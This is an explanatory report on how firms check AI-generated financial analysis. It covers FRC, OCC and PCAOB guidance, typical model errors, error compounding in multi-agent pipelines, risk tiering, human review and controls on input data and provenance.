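# Checking AI-generated financial analysis and assigning responsibility for its errors

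## What AI-generated financial analysis is and how it goes wrong

AI-generated financial analysis is written or numerical work about the finances of a company, a borrower or an investment that an AI tool has wholly or partly produced. An AI tool consists of one or more AI models and the data connections, prompts (the instructions given to the model), calculators and user interface built around them. Accountants, auditors, bankers and analysts use these tools to read filings and contracts, compute ratios, draft memos and flag risks. Machado (2026), in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech given for the European Central Bank's supervisory arm, said that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI in some form. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) named PwC and Deloitte among the accounting firms adopting AI agents to analyse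 financial statements.

### Four typical outputs

An **audit risk summary** lists the places where a company's accounts are most likely to be wrong. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the UK and sets their standards. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes an illustrative case in which a firm summarises a client's board minutes for this purpose. The audit team produces the summary, and the engagement partner, the named individual responsible for that audit, relies on it to decide what to test. Investors never see the summary, but they rely on the final audit opinion. If the summary leaves out a board discussion of a lawsuit, the team may never test whether the company has set aside enough money for it, and the firm may give a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material error (one whose size or nature could change a user's decision).

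Lending staff write a **credit memo** to set out a borrower's finances and recommend for or against a loan to the person or committee with authority to approve it. Banks surveyed by IACPM and McKinsey (2025) named drafting these memos among their priorities for generative AI. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) asks in its handbook for bank examiners whether the approver had enough documentation and analysis to make an informed decision. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* lists inadequate financial analysis as a weakness in a loan, and warns that a single commercial loan can be large enough to threaten a bank's financial condition. A memo that overstates a borrower's cash flow can lead the bank to lend money it doesn't get back.

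An analyst at a broker or fund manager produces an **equity research draft** by giving an AI tool a company's latest results and asking for a memo on its performance and prospects. The finished note carries the analyst's name, and portfolio managers and clients use it to decide whether to buy, hold or sell. A wrong growth rate can lead them to buy or sell when they shouldn't.

**Management commentary** is the part of an annual report in which a company explains its own results. Finance and investor relations staff draft it, directors approve it, and shareholders and lenders read it. The FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting* drew on 39 interviews and a survey with 103 responses, which closed in April 2026. Of the organisations surveyed, 39% were using generative AI in reporting and 31% were piloting it. The survey also found that 61% used it to draft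 narrative. This exceeds the share of current users, so the figure must either include pilots or exclude non-users. Interviewees described simpler tasks, such as updating last year's text or describing a chart in words. They said that even a small mistake in a public document can damage the reputation of the company and of the people behind it. Senior staff reported AI drafting much less often than junior staff did, which suggests that some of those who approve the commentary do not know how it was drafted.

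### Models, retrieval and agents

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to continue the text it receives, one fragment at a time. On its own, it cannot look up financial records. When asked for a company's 2024 revenue, it produces a likely continuation, which may not match the number in the accounts. The model can also take in only a limited amount of material at once, called its context window.

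A language model has no ledger in which to look up figures, so developers usually add retrieval. Before the model writes, another component searches a store of documents and places the passages that seem relevant in the context window. The model can then copy figures from those passages, but it can still copy the wrong row, and it cannot use a page that the search missed. For arithmetic, the model writes a formula or a piece of code, another program runs it, and the result goes back into the text.

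An agent is an AI tool that carries out several steps towards a goal and has some freedom to choose them. An agent told to draft a credit memo might open the borrower's accounts, extract the figures, send them to a calculator, write the draft and compare it with the bank's template. Usually one model, the orchestrator, proposes the next step. Designers can leave that choice open or fix the whole sequence in advance. They can also add control points, where the agent must stop for a person to check or authorise something.

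### The FRC's three risks

The FRC published its guidance on 30 March 2026 and described it as the first from any audit regulator. The guidance is for the central technical teams of audit firms and creates no new duties. Its vocabulary is also useful well outside auditing because it separates three situations that people tend to describe simply as "the AI got it wrong".

*Deficient output* is the familiar case in which the tool produces something faulty. The model is not always the cause. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and the tool gives weight to the wrong things because some of the memo is out of date.

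*Misuse of output* means that the tool worked as intended but a person drew the wrong conclusion from its output, so more accurate software would not prevent the mistake. For example, an auditor might use a tool to find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts, mistake the result for a summary of the contracts as a whole, and never look for other obligations that the company should have provided for. An auditor might also treat a tool's risk rating as a conclusion when the firm meant it only to inform the auditor's own judgement.

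The risk of *non-compliant methodology* lies with the firm, whose approved method may fall short of auditing standards even when the tool performs well and the staff follow instructions. For example, an AI tool can examine every contract a company has signed, where a human team would test a sample, but the tool's evidence about any one contract may be weaker. If the firm's manual gives too much weight to the fact that every contract was examined, every audit that uses the method will be deficient.

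### Five faults in the output

The FRC distinguishes five faults of language models within deficient output. It says these faults arise because the models reproduce patterns "without true understanding", depend on their training data, and have finite capacity and a finite context window. It is debatable whether the remark about understanding still fits the best models, but the faults are easy to find in recent tests.

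**Hallucination** is information that the model has made up and presents as fact. For example, a tool might fill a gap in a table of debt ratios with a plausible 2.4 when the accounts contain no such figure. Invented references are also hallucinations, and have led Big Four accounting firms to withdraw reports. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on real financial tasks, found occasional fabricated values in otherwise valid results, which only a detailed inspection would reveal.

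An **omission** is missing information that the analysis should include. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a memo on Home Depot that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote from the company's filings. The memo lists comparable sales growth, a central measure for any retailer, as "not disclosed" in three places, but the earnings release in the agent's source files shows a rise of 0.8%.

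**Distortion** misrepresents what information means. The same memo lists $52.8 billion in building materials sales and $39.7 billion in total company sales under its heading for the latest quarter. Sales of one product category cannot exceed total sales, so the $52.8 billion is almost certainly a full-year figure, probably genuine but mislabeled as quarterly.

**Faulty reasoning** covers conclusions that do not follow. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which had agents build financial spreadsheets, some agents paid staff a full monthly salary twice a month because the payroll ran every two weeks, which doubled the wage bill. The benchmark classifies this as misread instructions, but in the FRC's terms it is an illogical conclusion. Better models still make such errors. Among the strongest agents tested, misreading and poor professional judgement accounted for 85% of the failed attempts, and faults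 in building or delivering the spreadsheet for 13%. An analysis can also be wrong when its calculations run without error, for example if it uses the wrong year's revenue. Of 190 wrong answers by a financial agent in *FinVerify* (2026), two came from arithmetic, signs or accounting identities and 32 from a wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation.

**Inconsistency** occurs when an output contradicts itself or an earlier output for no good reason. The Home Depot memo reports that decor sales fell by 0.3%, then states in the next sentence that no listed driver declined. Inconsistency between outputs is harder to see. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes a model that scaled companies' scores differently in comparable queries, which makes a ranking based on those scores meaningless.

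Luo and colleagues had four agents write 1,440 memos on 30 large US companies, split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each claim against the official documents that the agents had worked from. Those documents contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If each of *n* claims has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is much larger than *p* when a memo makes fifty or sixty claims. For Codex, which had the highest error rate and made 63 claims a memo, this formula predicts errors in about two-thirds of memos. The actual share was 37% because Codex's errors were concentrated in fewer memos, with six or more errors in 25 of its 360 memos.

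Some of the contradicted claims in these figures may be trivial, because Luo and colleagues did not measure materiality. Human checkers re-examined 200 of the contradictions and upheld 188. The figures also miss some serious errors, because claims about events after the reporting period often counted as unverified. Nothing in the text marks out a wrong sentence for the reader, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes it easier to miss.

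### How small errors grow

Agents and other multi-step tools add a further problem, which the FRC calls combination risk. One component's slight error can grow as others build on it (amplification). Information can lose its meaning through repeated summarising, even when every component works as it should (information distortion). Components can also misinterpret each other's output (interface risk), as when one passes on a figure in thousands and the next treats it as millions.

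*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives a worked example in which four agents act as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer, and each receives only the previous agent's text. The researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a year-on-year rise of 8.3%. The writer describes this rise as "significant cost headwinds" and adds supply chain disruption as the cause. The reviewer, which has no access to the filings, finds the reasoning sound. To find the error, someone checking the final text would have to trace its claims back to the original figure and know enough to doubt it.

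One study tested whether errors become harder to spot as they pass through a pipeline of AI agents. It planted 346 false figures after the first step and had a separate model, which did not have the filings, look for suspicious claims at each stage. The model caught 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher agent's output, 60.4% after the analyst, 53.2% after the writer and 50.9% at the end. The largest drop came at the first handover, where a raw figure became a calculation. The errors were artificial and the pipeline ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model by late 2026, so the percentages will not apply to current tools. The cause of the drop does not depend on the model's age, because a ratio does not show the figures used to calculate it.

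### Standards, rules, guidance and liability

When such an error reaches someone who relies on it, several kinds of obligation may apply, and they differ in who can enforce them.

| Kind | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Professional standard | ISQM (UK) 1 on quality management in audit firms; ISA (UK) 220 on the quality of a single audit | Binding on UK auditors. A breach can bring disciplinary action even if nobody lost money. |
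| Law or regulator's rule | The US limits on lending to one borrower, 12 CFR 32 | Binding on the banks it covers. The supervisor enforces it. |
| Guidance | The FRC's guidance of March 2026 | Not binding in itself. It shows what a regulator or professional body regards as good practice. |
| Civil liability | An investor's or client's claim for compensation | A court decides whether the defendant owed a legal duty, broke it and caused the loss. |

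In civil claims, the loss is usually pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Courts are more cautious about compensating this kind of loss.

A document's title is a poor guide to its legal status. The US "Interagency Guidelines Establishing Standards for Safety and Soundness" are, despite their name, part of a federal regulation, as an appendix to 12 CFR 30. A supervisor can require a bank that falls short of them to submit a plan to fix the problem. The OCC's handbook, which quotes them at length, is guidance for examiners.

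Most of the recent texts about AI are guidance. *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026) reported guidance from the main US accountancy body in October. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) described guidance from the FRC in November. The FRC guidance covers the threat to auditors' independence when they pass AI-derived insights to the companies they audit, but it does not ban AI.

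It would be a mistake to treat all this as optional. ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*, written by two lawyers, advises firms to treat alignment with the March guidance as "a compliance priority", since the FRC presents it as a foundation for future work. *FRC updates UK audit enforcement rules with wider resolution options* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the FRC revised its enforcement procedure in June, giving it more ways to act on a failed audit. Firms also remain responsible for risks that guidance doesn't cover. US regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the model-risk guidance they issued in April 2026, but *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an American Banker opinion piece, argues that banks are still obliged to manage the risks.

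All of these obligations fall on people and firms. Responsibility for a task belongs to whoever carries it out, and a firm can hand much of that work to a junior, a contractor or an agent. Accountability means answering for the result, and it does not transfer when the work is delegated. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), which announced the guidance, states that "the human auditor is always accountable". Machado similarly told bankers that "AI does not dilute responsibility", using "responsibility" for what is here called accountability. European supervisors keep finding unclear accountability more than banks that blame their software. IT, data scientists, business lines and control staff each own part of the tool, and nobody clearly answers for the decision.

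## Deciding what a tool may do and how much checking it needs

Because the firm answers for the result, it first has to decide what staff may use an AI tool for. A good description of the permitted use is specific. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank might write down: what the tool is and is not for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person may need to review its work or suspend it. For a tool that drafts credit memos, the entry might read: "The tool drafts the financial section from the borrower's audited accounts. It does not recommend or price a loan. It writes only to the drafts folder. It refers borrowers without audited accounts to a lending officer."

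Under the FRC's non-binding guidance, a firm certifies (tests and approves) a tool for a stated use, so it might approve a tool to find leases in a set of contracts but not to value them. The firm decides how broadly to define each use. Broader definitions mean fewer certifications, but each one takes more work.

Narrow limits on a tool's use make it easier to design, test and teach, but the firm gets less out of it. The FRC lists circumstances that may justify stricter rules, including serious harm to the audit if the output is wrong, tests that covered only a few prompts, results that change with small changes in wording, and a pilot in which teams used the tool badly. It also lists the possibility that reviewers may not reliably spot the tool's errors. In that case, more review would add little, and it may be better to restrict the tool's use.

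Once the firm has defined the use, it can ask what would happen if the answer were wrong. Suppose a tool reports a company's interest cover (its profit divided by its interest bill) as 3.1 when the true figure is 2.1. If a banker is using the figure to choose which companies to telephone, the banker wastes a call. If the figure goes into a credit memo for a loan that requires cover of at least 2.5, the error hides a breach, and the bank may lend on terms it would have refused. The second use needs far more checking. How much checking a use needs depends on who will rely on the output, how much money is at stake, whether anyone can undo the result, and what other checks could catch an error before it does harm.

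### Appropriate confidence

The FRC's target is "appropriate confidence" in the quality of an output, with no set percentage. Firms must use professional judgement to decide how much confidence each use requires, based on how people will use and rely on the output. An auditor who relies on the output as audit evidence must judge how much evidence it provides and how good that evidence is, as well as whether the output is accurate. For example, a tool might copy the signature date from every contract correctly, but those dates would provide little evidence of whether the company had earned the revenue.

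A firm can build this confidence in four ways:

- **Design and development.** The firm can split a hard task into steps, make the model cite its sources, send arithmetic to a calculator and limit what the tool is able to do.
- **Certification.** The firm examines the tool's inputs and construction where it can, and tests the outputs for the intended use.
- **Staff education and governance.** Staff learn when the tool is suitable and where it tends to fail, and the firm sets rules on matters such as who may write prompts.
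- **Human review and oversight.** A competent person examines the final output, or supervises an agent while it works.

A firm that is strong in one of these may need less of another. If a tool performs well in tests and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that a lighter review may be enough. If staff write their own prompts, the firm's central tests are a weaker guide to what the tool will do in practice, and a fuller review may be appropriate.

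A more reliable tool can make up for less review. Suppose a tool leaves something important out of 10 summaries in every 100, and a reviewer who reads the source documents catches 8 of the 10, so two faulty summaries get through. A tool that fails only twice in 100 would let through the same number without review. But the firm can rely on that failure rate only if it tested the tool on similar documents and staff use it as the testers did. Dropping the review therefore makes the firm depend more on the tool's quality, its testing and how staff use it.

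For this reason the FRC suggests that some activity of each kind may be appropriate for every tool. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who sat on the working group that contributed to the guidance, said that no firm can guarantee the right output every time because the possible inputs are too varied. He was speaking in *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article from ICAEW, one of the UK's main accountancy bodies. In the same article, Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, said that smaller firms lack the specialist technology and methodology teams that the guidance assumes and depend heavily on outside providers. A firm that buys its tool has little say in the design and often cannot inspect the components. The FRC does not rule out components that cannot be inspected, but says that the firm may need to test more. A small firm may find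 it easier to add review than to build a testing programme, but it would then lose much of the time the tool was meant to save.

A firm can have appropriate confidence in an AI tool even if the tool makes no fewer errors than the old method. An audit aims to reduce the risk of giving the wrong opinion to an acceptable level. The FRC therefore lets a firm accept a higher risk of faulty output if the AI procedure, faults included, still leaves less audit risk than the alternatives would.

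### The FRC's two examples

The FRC applies these ideas to two imaginary tools, and reaches opposite answers on whether a person must check everything the tool has read.

One tool summarises board minutes, which it first splits into passages with fixed reference numbers. The model summarises each meeting separately, then looks across all the meetings for themes that no single set of minutes would reveal, and combines the two results. Specialists write the prompts, which tell the model to include a matter when in doubt and to cite the passage behind every statement. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and certifies it without requiring perfect accuracy.

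The auditor must still read the minutes in full, and must study the cited passages more closely where the summary contradicts what the auditor knew about the company or affects the risk assessment. The tool saves less time than a manager might hope, but it directs attention to the important passages and may find a pattern the auditor would have missed. The imaginary firm considered whether a more complex system might make reading the minutes unnecessary. It doubted that the models of early 2026 could be consistent enough, and judged a simple tool plus a full reading to be more efficient. A firm could decide differently now if its own tests supported it.

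The other tool chooses which sales contracts an auditor should test when checking revenue. It extracts signs of risk from every contract. Some are plain facts, such as a refund clause or a term longer than a set limit. The model uses a separate prompt to assess each sign that needs judgement, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. A calculator then turns the results into a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

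The FRC gives no formula, but a simple version would be a weighted sum:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x* is 1 if a sign of risk is present and 0 if it is absent, and *w* is the weight the firm's accounting experts give that sign. Suppose a refund clause has a weight of 2, a long term has a weight of 1, and the tool selects contracts that score 4 or more. A long contract with a refund clause scores 3, so the auditor doesn't test it unless the firm lowers the threshold to 3. With a lower threshold, the tool catches more of the risky contracts, but the auditor has more to test.

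The firm sets the threshold by deciding how much assurance it needs about revenue and subtracting what its other procedures will provide. This procedure must supply the rest. The firm already knows what tests the auditor will run on the selected contracts, so it can judge how good the selection has to be.

Nobody reviews the tool's classification of each contract. The auditor considers whether the selection as a whole fits what the team knows about the company, and answers questions that the tool flags as uncertain. While testing the selected contracts, the auditor also watches for signs that the tool has ranked contracts badly.

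### Why the answers differ

The consequence of an error determines how much total confidence the firm needs, but the firm can get that confidence from different sources. This is why the contract tool's output can get less checking than the summary, even though the tool's selection leads directly to audit evidence and the summary only helps the auditor plan.

If the contract tool wrongly marks a harmless contract as risky, the auditor loses some time testing it. The dangerous error is a risky contract that scores too low, and the firm can make that less likely by lowering the score at which contracts are marked. The minutes summary has no such setting, and if it omits a lawsuit, the most direct way to find out is to read the minutes.

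The work a check takes also matters. An auditor can read a year's board minutes, but reading every contract would defeat the purpose of a tool that chooses among them. The contract tool does the same narrow job each time, in a sequence that people have fixed, and the firm tests its steps both separately and together. Because auditors don't review each contract, which could change the result, the FRC regards the tool's performance in those tests as a good proxy for its performance in real audits.

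The contract tool also compares well with older methods. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 contracts contain a revenue problem. A random sample of 50 would, on average, include one of them and miss 19. A tool that chose 50 contracts and found 12 of the 20 would miss eight. The real gap would be smaller because auditors often choose contracts by risk already, but the tool can improve the audit without being perfect.

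However, the tool in the contract example refers a clause to a person only when the model flags uncertainty, and the FRC warns that models can sound confident when they are wrong. If the model misreads a clause without flagging uncertainty, no person sees the mistake. Watching for problems while testing the selected contracts gives only indirect evidence about the rest. A firm could also test a few low-scoring contracts at random. The FRC's example does not include this step, although the FRC says its examples leave out some relevant safeguards.

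### How US bank examiners approach the question

An audit firm's tools mostly produce information, but a bank's tools may also move money, which US bank regulators have emphasized more. On 4 November 2026 the OCC, which regulates US national banks, published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the examiners who inspect those banks.

In the title, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It took the term from Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October. A bank that uses a chatbot to draft letters is therefore using SI, and the term does not imply that the machine outthinks people. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic tools. The OCC's April guidance on model risk,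 *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), had left those tools for a planned request for information.

The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups them under six pillars. Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
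| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the tool and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
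| Assurance | What shows that the controls work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

The framework also illustrates how to sort uses into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying a use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how far the bank lets the tool act on its behalf) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster lists other factors from the framework, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is and how well anyone can explain the result. Uses in which failure would do more harm may call for less autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent validation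 (a check that the model is sound and fit for its purpose).

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and did not intend it to create enforceable standards. Banks will probably study it anyway, because it shows what an examiner may ask about. They must still operate safely and soundly, whatever technology they use.

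State bank examiners received their own guide about seven weeks earlier. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported on 16 September that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use if they wish. Like the OCC framework, the state guide is written for examiners, uses tiers and leaves examiners discretion. An examiner using the guide may well ask for the reasoning behind a classification, so a state-supervised bank should be ready to produce it.

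### Three uses compared

The FRC's and OCC's criteria suggest different controls for each of the three uses in the table below, though neither body has classified these uses. The ledger in the last column is the company's record of its transactions.

| | Internal drafting | Client-facing valuation | Agent that posts ledger entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted use** | Drafts notes for a colleague to edit | Prepares a valuation for a qualified person to approve | Records routine transactions within set limits |
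| **If it is wrong** | The colleague loses time, if the error goes no further | The client may buy or sell at the wrong price | The accounts are wrong, and payments or reports may follow from them |
| **Can the firm undo it?** | Easily | Rarely, once the client has acted | Usually, if someone finds the error in time |
| **Transfer of agency** | Low | Low, if a person decides what to send | High |
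| **Main safeguards** | Staff training and the colleague's ordinary reading | Full human review before release | Restricted permissions, control points and monitoring |
| **Overall level of control** | Light | Heavy | Heavy |

The valuation needs heavy checking even though the tool takes no action, because a small error in one assumption can change the result greatly. A common method values a business as *C* / (*r* − *g*), where *C* is next year's cash flow, *r* is the annual return investors require and *g* is the cash flow's growth rate. With a cash flow of £10 million, a required return of 9% and growth of 2%, the business is worth about £143 million. If the tool uses 3% growth by mistake, the value rises to about £167 million. A buyer relying on the higher figure could overpay by about £24 million, so a competent person should check the assumptions and the calculation before the client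 sees either.

The ledger agent is hard to check because it posts so many entries. If it posts 4,000 a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong, it makes 20 errors a month, most of them probably small. Requiring a person to approve every entry would remove much of the agent's benefit, and that person might soon start approving entries without checking them. The firm can limit the damage by restricting the agent to certain accounts, blocking it from posting to closed periods, and adding a control point for entries above a set amount. Someone also needs to watch the remaining entries. The OCC calls this kind of supervision "human-on-the-loop", and Morrison Foerster explains that it requires both the authority and the practical ability to step in.

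Internal drafting is the easiest use to misjudge. Credit memos and audit risk summaries are internal, but a loan or an audit opinion may depend on them, so they need as much checking as the valuation. The light checking in the table is enough for a draft only if the recipient will redo the analysis or use the draft for something minor.

### The risk of under-classification

Critics can fairly object that this approach lets firms classify their own tools. A lower tier means less testing and review, so a firm that wants to deploy a tool quickly has a reason to choose one. The official texts make that choice easier to defend because they rely on professional judgement and on words such as "may" and "could", so an examiner who disagrees with a classification cannot point to a fixed rule that the firm has broken.

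The OCC's criteria also leave room for circular reasoning. The amount of human oversight helps determine a tool's tier, which in turn helps determine how much oversight the bank applies. A bank could put a tool in a low tier because a person reviews its output, then cut the review because the tier is low. A bank can avoid this by classifying the use as if nobody were checking the output, choosing the controls, and only then judging the risk that remains.

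Tiers can also be too broad. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, calls this "under-classification" and gives the example of AAA credit ratings in the early 2000s. Markets and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, from sound corporate debt to the top slices of complex securities built from much riskier loans. Putting meeting notes and credit memos in the same "internal use" tier would repeat the mistake on a smaller scale.

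Defenders of judgement can reply that a fixed rule would also have faults. A rule based on how advanced the technology is would put the OCC's simple payment agent in a lower tier than the drafting model, when it should be in a higher one. The AAA example partly supports them, because the trouble there came from trusting a label without examining what it covered. A low tier also does not protect a firm that assigned it wrongly. ISQM (UK) 1 is binding and still requires UK audit firms to have a system of quality management that gives reasonable assurance that their audits meet professional standards.

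The reply is most convincing for agents, because outsiders can check much of the classification, such as whether an agent has permission to post to the ledger. A firm cannot plausibly describe an agent with that permission as a drafting aid. The objection is stronger for written analysis, because the risk depends on how much people rely on the text, and that can change even if the tool does not. The FRC suggests that firms monitor their tools and consider recertifying them when their use changes materially. For a drafting tool, one useful sign of reliance is how often staff pass on its work unchanged. If lending officers send most AI-drafted memos to the credit committee unedited, the bank should classify the tool as one that writes credit memos.

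## Controlling the data that the tool reads

Limits on a tool's use do not correct an analysis that starts from the wrong documents, such as last year's accounts. The FRC calls this information quality risk and warns, in non-binding guidance, that misleading, incomplete, irrelevant or badly catalogued sources can all make an output deficient. Its main remedy is to provide complete and accurate sources and catalogue them so that the tool finds them consistently, but it leaves firms to work out the detail.

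### The input controls

A firm usually starts with a list of approved sources. For a credit memo tool, the list might contain the borrower's signed accounts, its management accounts, the loan agreement and the bank's record of past repayments. The list should also state which source prevails when two disagree, because a sales presentation and audited accounts often give different figures for the same year. The firm should decide separately whether the tool may search the internet. The FRC considers the risk of poor-quality information potentially higher with internet search than with sources the firm curates itself, and suggests that a firm that cannot evaluate a source may need to review the output more fully.

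Each dataset on the list needs an owner, a named person who decides what the data means, approves changes and gets errors fixed. The owner should normally come from the business, not from IT, because an IT department can keep a revenue table running for years without knowing whether it includes sales tax. When nobody owns the data, an analyst who finds an error tends to correct a private copy, and the tool keeps reading the uncorrected original.

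The firm then checks that the data is complete and accurate. Software can do much of this before the model receives the data. The FRC suggests an input schema, which is a set of rules on structure or content for each type of input. A schema for a ledger extract could reject any file that lacks a currency column or contains dates outside the financial year. Scanned documents need an extra check because the software that turns an image into text may read £3.8 million as £8.8 million. Comparing the sum of a scanned table's lines with the printed total will expose a single misread digit.

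Access rights determine which data the tool can read for each user. If an audit firm keeps all its clients' papers in one searchable store, a question about one retailer's margins can return passages from a competitor's file. Telling the model to ignore the competitor's file is a weak safeguard, since the model has already received the confidential text. Filtering the store before the search is safer, because the tool then finds only what the user is allowed to open.

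Every document also needs a version number and three dates: the end of the period it covers, the day its issuer published it and the day the firm loaded it. Suppose a company's accounts cover the year to 31 December 2024. The company publishes them on 12 March 2025, and a bank loads them on 2 June. Nobody outside the company could have used the accounts before 12 March, and the bank's tool could not use them before 2 June.

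Each passage also needs a permanent identifier. Page numbers are unsuitable because a paragraph may move to another page when a PDF is reissued. A code such as ACC-2024/v2/note-4/para-3 identifies the document, the version and the passage. When a corrected version arrives, the firm gives its passages new codes and keeps the old codes, so a citation in an earlier memo still leads to the words the model read.

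### Following one revenue figure

These controls let a firm record a figure's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it afterwards. Banks call much the same thing data lineage. *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a newsletter from the Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors, describes data lineage as the traceability of data from its origin to its final use.

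Suppose a manufacturer applying for a bank loan has a ledger with 18,240 revenue entries for 2025, totalling £48,600,000. The manufacturer exports the entries to a file. The bank's staff summarise them by month and load the summary into the tool's retrieval index, the searchable store of passages. The tool then writes in its memo that revenue was £48.6 million.

| Stage | What happens to the figure | What to record |
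|---|---|---|
| Ledger | The entries add up to £48,600,000 | Company, account codes, period, currency and the date the company closed its books |
| Extract | A query copies the entries to a file | Who ran the query and when, its exact filters, the number of rows, the total and the file's digital fingerprint |
| Retrieval index | Software splits the monthly summary into passages, where the total appears as 48,600 under the heading "£000" | Source extract, document version, passage identifier, units and date loaded |
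| AI memo | The model receives the passage, converts thousands to millions and writes the sentence | Passage identifier, model version, and any calculation or rounding |

The digital fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the contents of a file. If anyone changes one character, the code changes, so the bank can show that the file it loaded is the file the borrower sent. A credit officer who doubts the £48.6 million can trace the figure from the memo to the passage, then to the extract, and then to the ledger.

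This trail does not show whether every row survived the journey. For that, the bank compares a reconciliation total, the sum of the amounts, before and after each transfer:

*D* = *T*(ledger) − *T*(extract)

Suppose the extract has 18,212 rows and adds up to £47,190,000. Then *D* is £1,410,000, and 28 rows are missing. Investigation shows that the query selected only entries dated before 31 December, when it should have included that day's sales too. Without the comparison, the memo would have understated revenue by 2.9%, and no reader would have noticed, because £47.2 million is just as plausible as £48.6 million.

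A difference of zero between the totals is good evidence, but not proof, that the data matches the ledger. If the query drops a £50,000 invoice and a £50,000 credit note, the total stays the same, although the row count falls by two. If it drops one row and duplicates another for the same amount, both the total and the row count will match. Comparing separate totals for each month, customer and currency makes it less likely that errors will cancel out. Reconciling the data to the ledger cannot reveal sales that the company never recorded or fictitious sales that it did record.

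### US standards on electronic evidence

Binding standards partly cover control of this data in audits of companies listed in the US. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these standards. In June 2024 it amended AS 1105, on audit evidence, and AS 2301, on how auditors respond to risks, to address "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software tools to analyse electronic information (PCAOB, 2024). According to the PCAOB, the amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. If a company's fiscal year is the calendar year, they first apply to its 2026 audit, which its auditor will probably finish in early 2027.

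CalCPA, an accountants' society in California, points out that the amendments do not deal with AI specifically or with how firms govern AI tools. An auditor who uses AI to match sales to payments must still comply with them, because the matching is an analysis of electronic information.

AS 1105 already required auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces itself, such as a ledger, or to test the controls over it. The new paragraph .10A covers electronic information that the company received from outsiders and passed on to the auditor, such as cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders. The auditor must understand where this information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, and must then test whether the company modified it or test the company's controls over it.

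In July 2025, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, told the PCAOB that some members were worried about their ability to comply with this requirement (CAQ, 2025). That September, the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) gave some relief. The PCAOB will not treat a lack of separate testing as a breach if the auditor concludes that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. The auditor must still understand the source and the process.

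The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), which is nonbinding staff guidance, illustrates when auditors need to test data that a company received from outside. An auditor testing many small, low-risk expenses can use the suppliers' PDF invoices without separate testing if the company stores them exactly as they arrived. In another example, a company receives a daily feed of customer payments from its bank and converts it into another format for its own system. The auditor compares every settled sale with that feed, but also has to check a selection of the payments against reliable bank statements or test the controls over the conversion.

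An AI tool can match all 100,000 of a company's sales to payments in a bank feed and report no exceptions. But if the company's software altered the payment data before the tool read it, the match is little evidence that the recorded sales are accurate.

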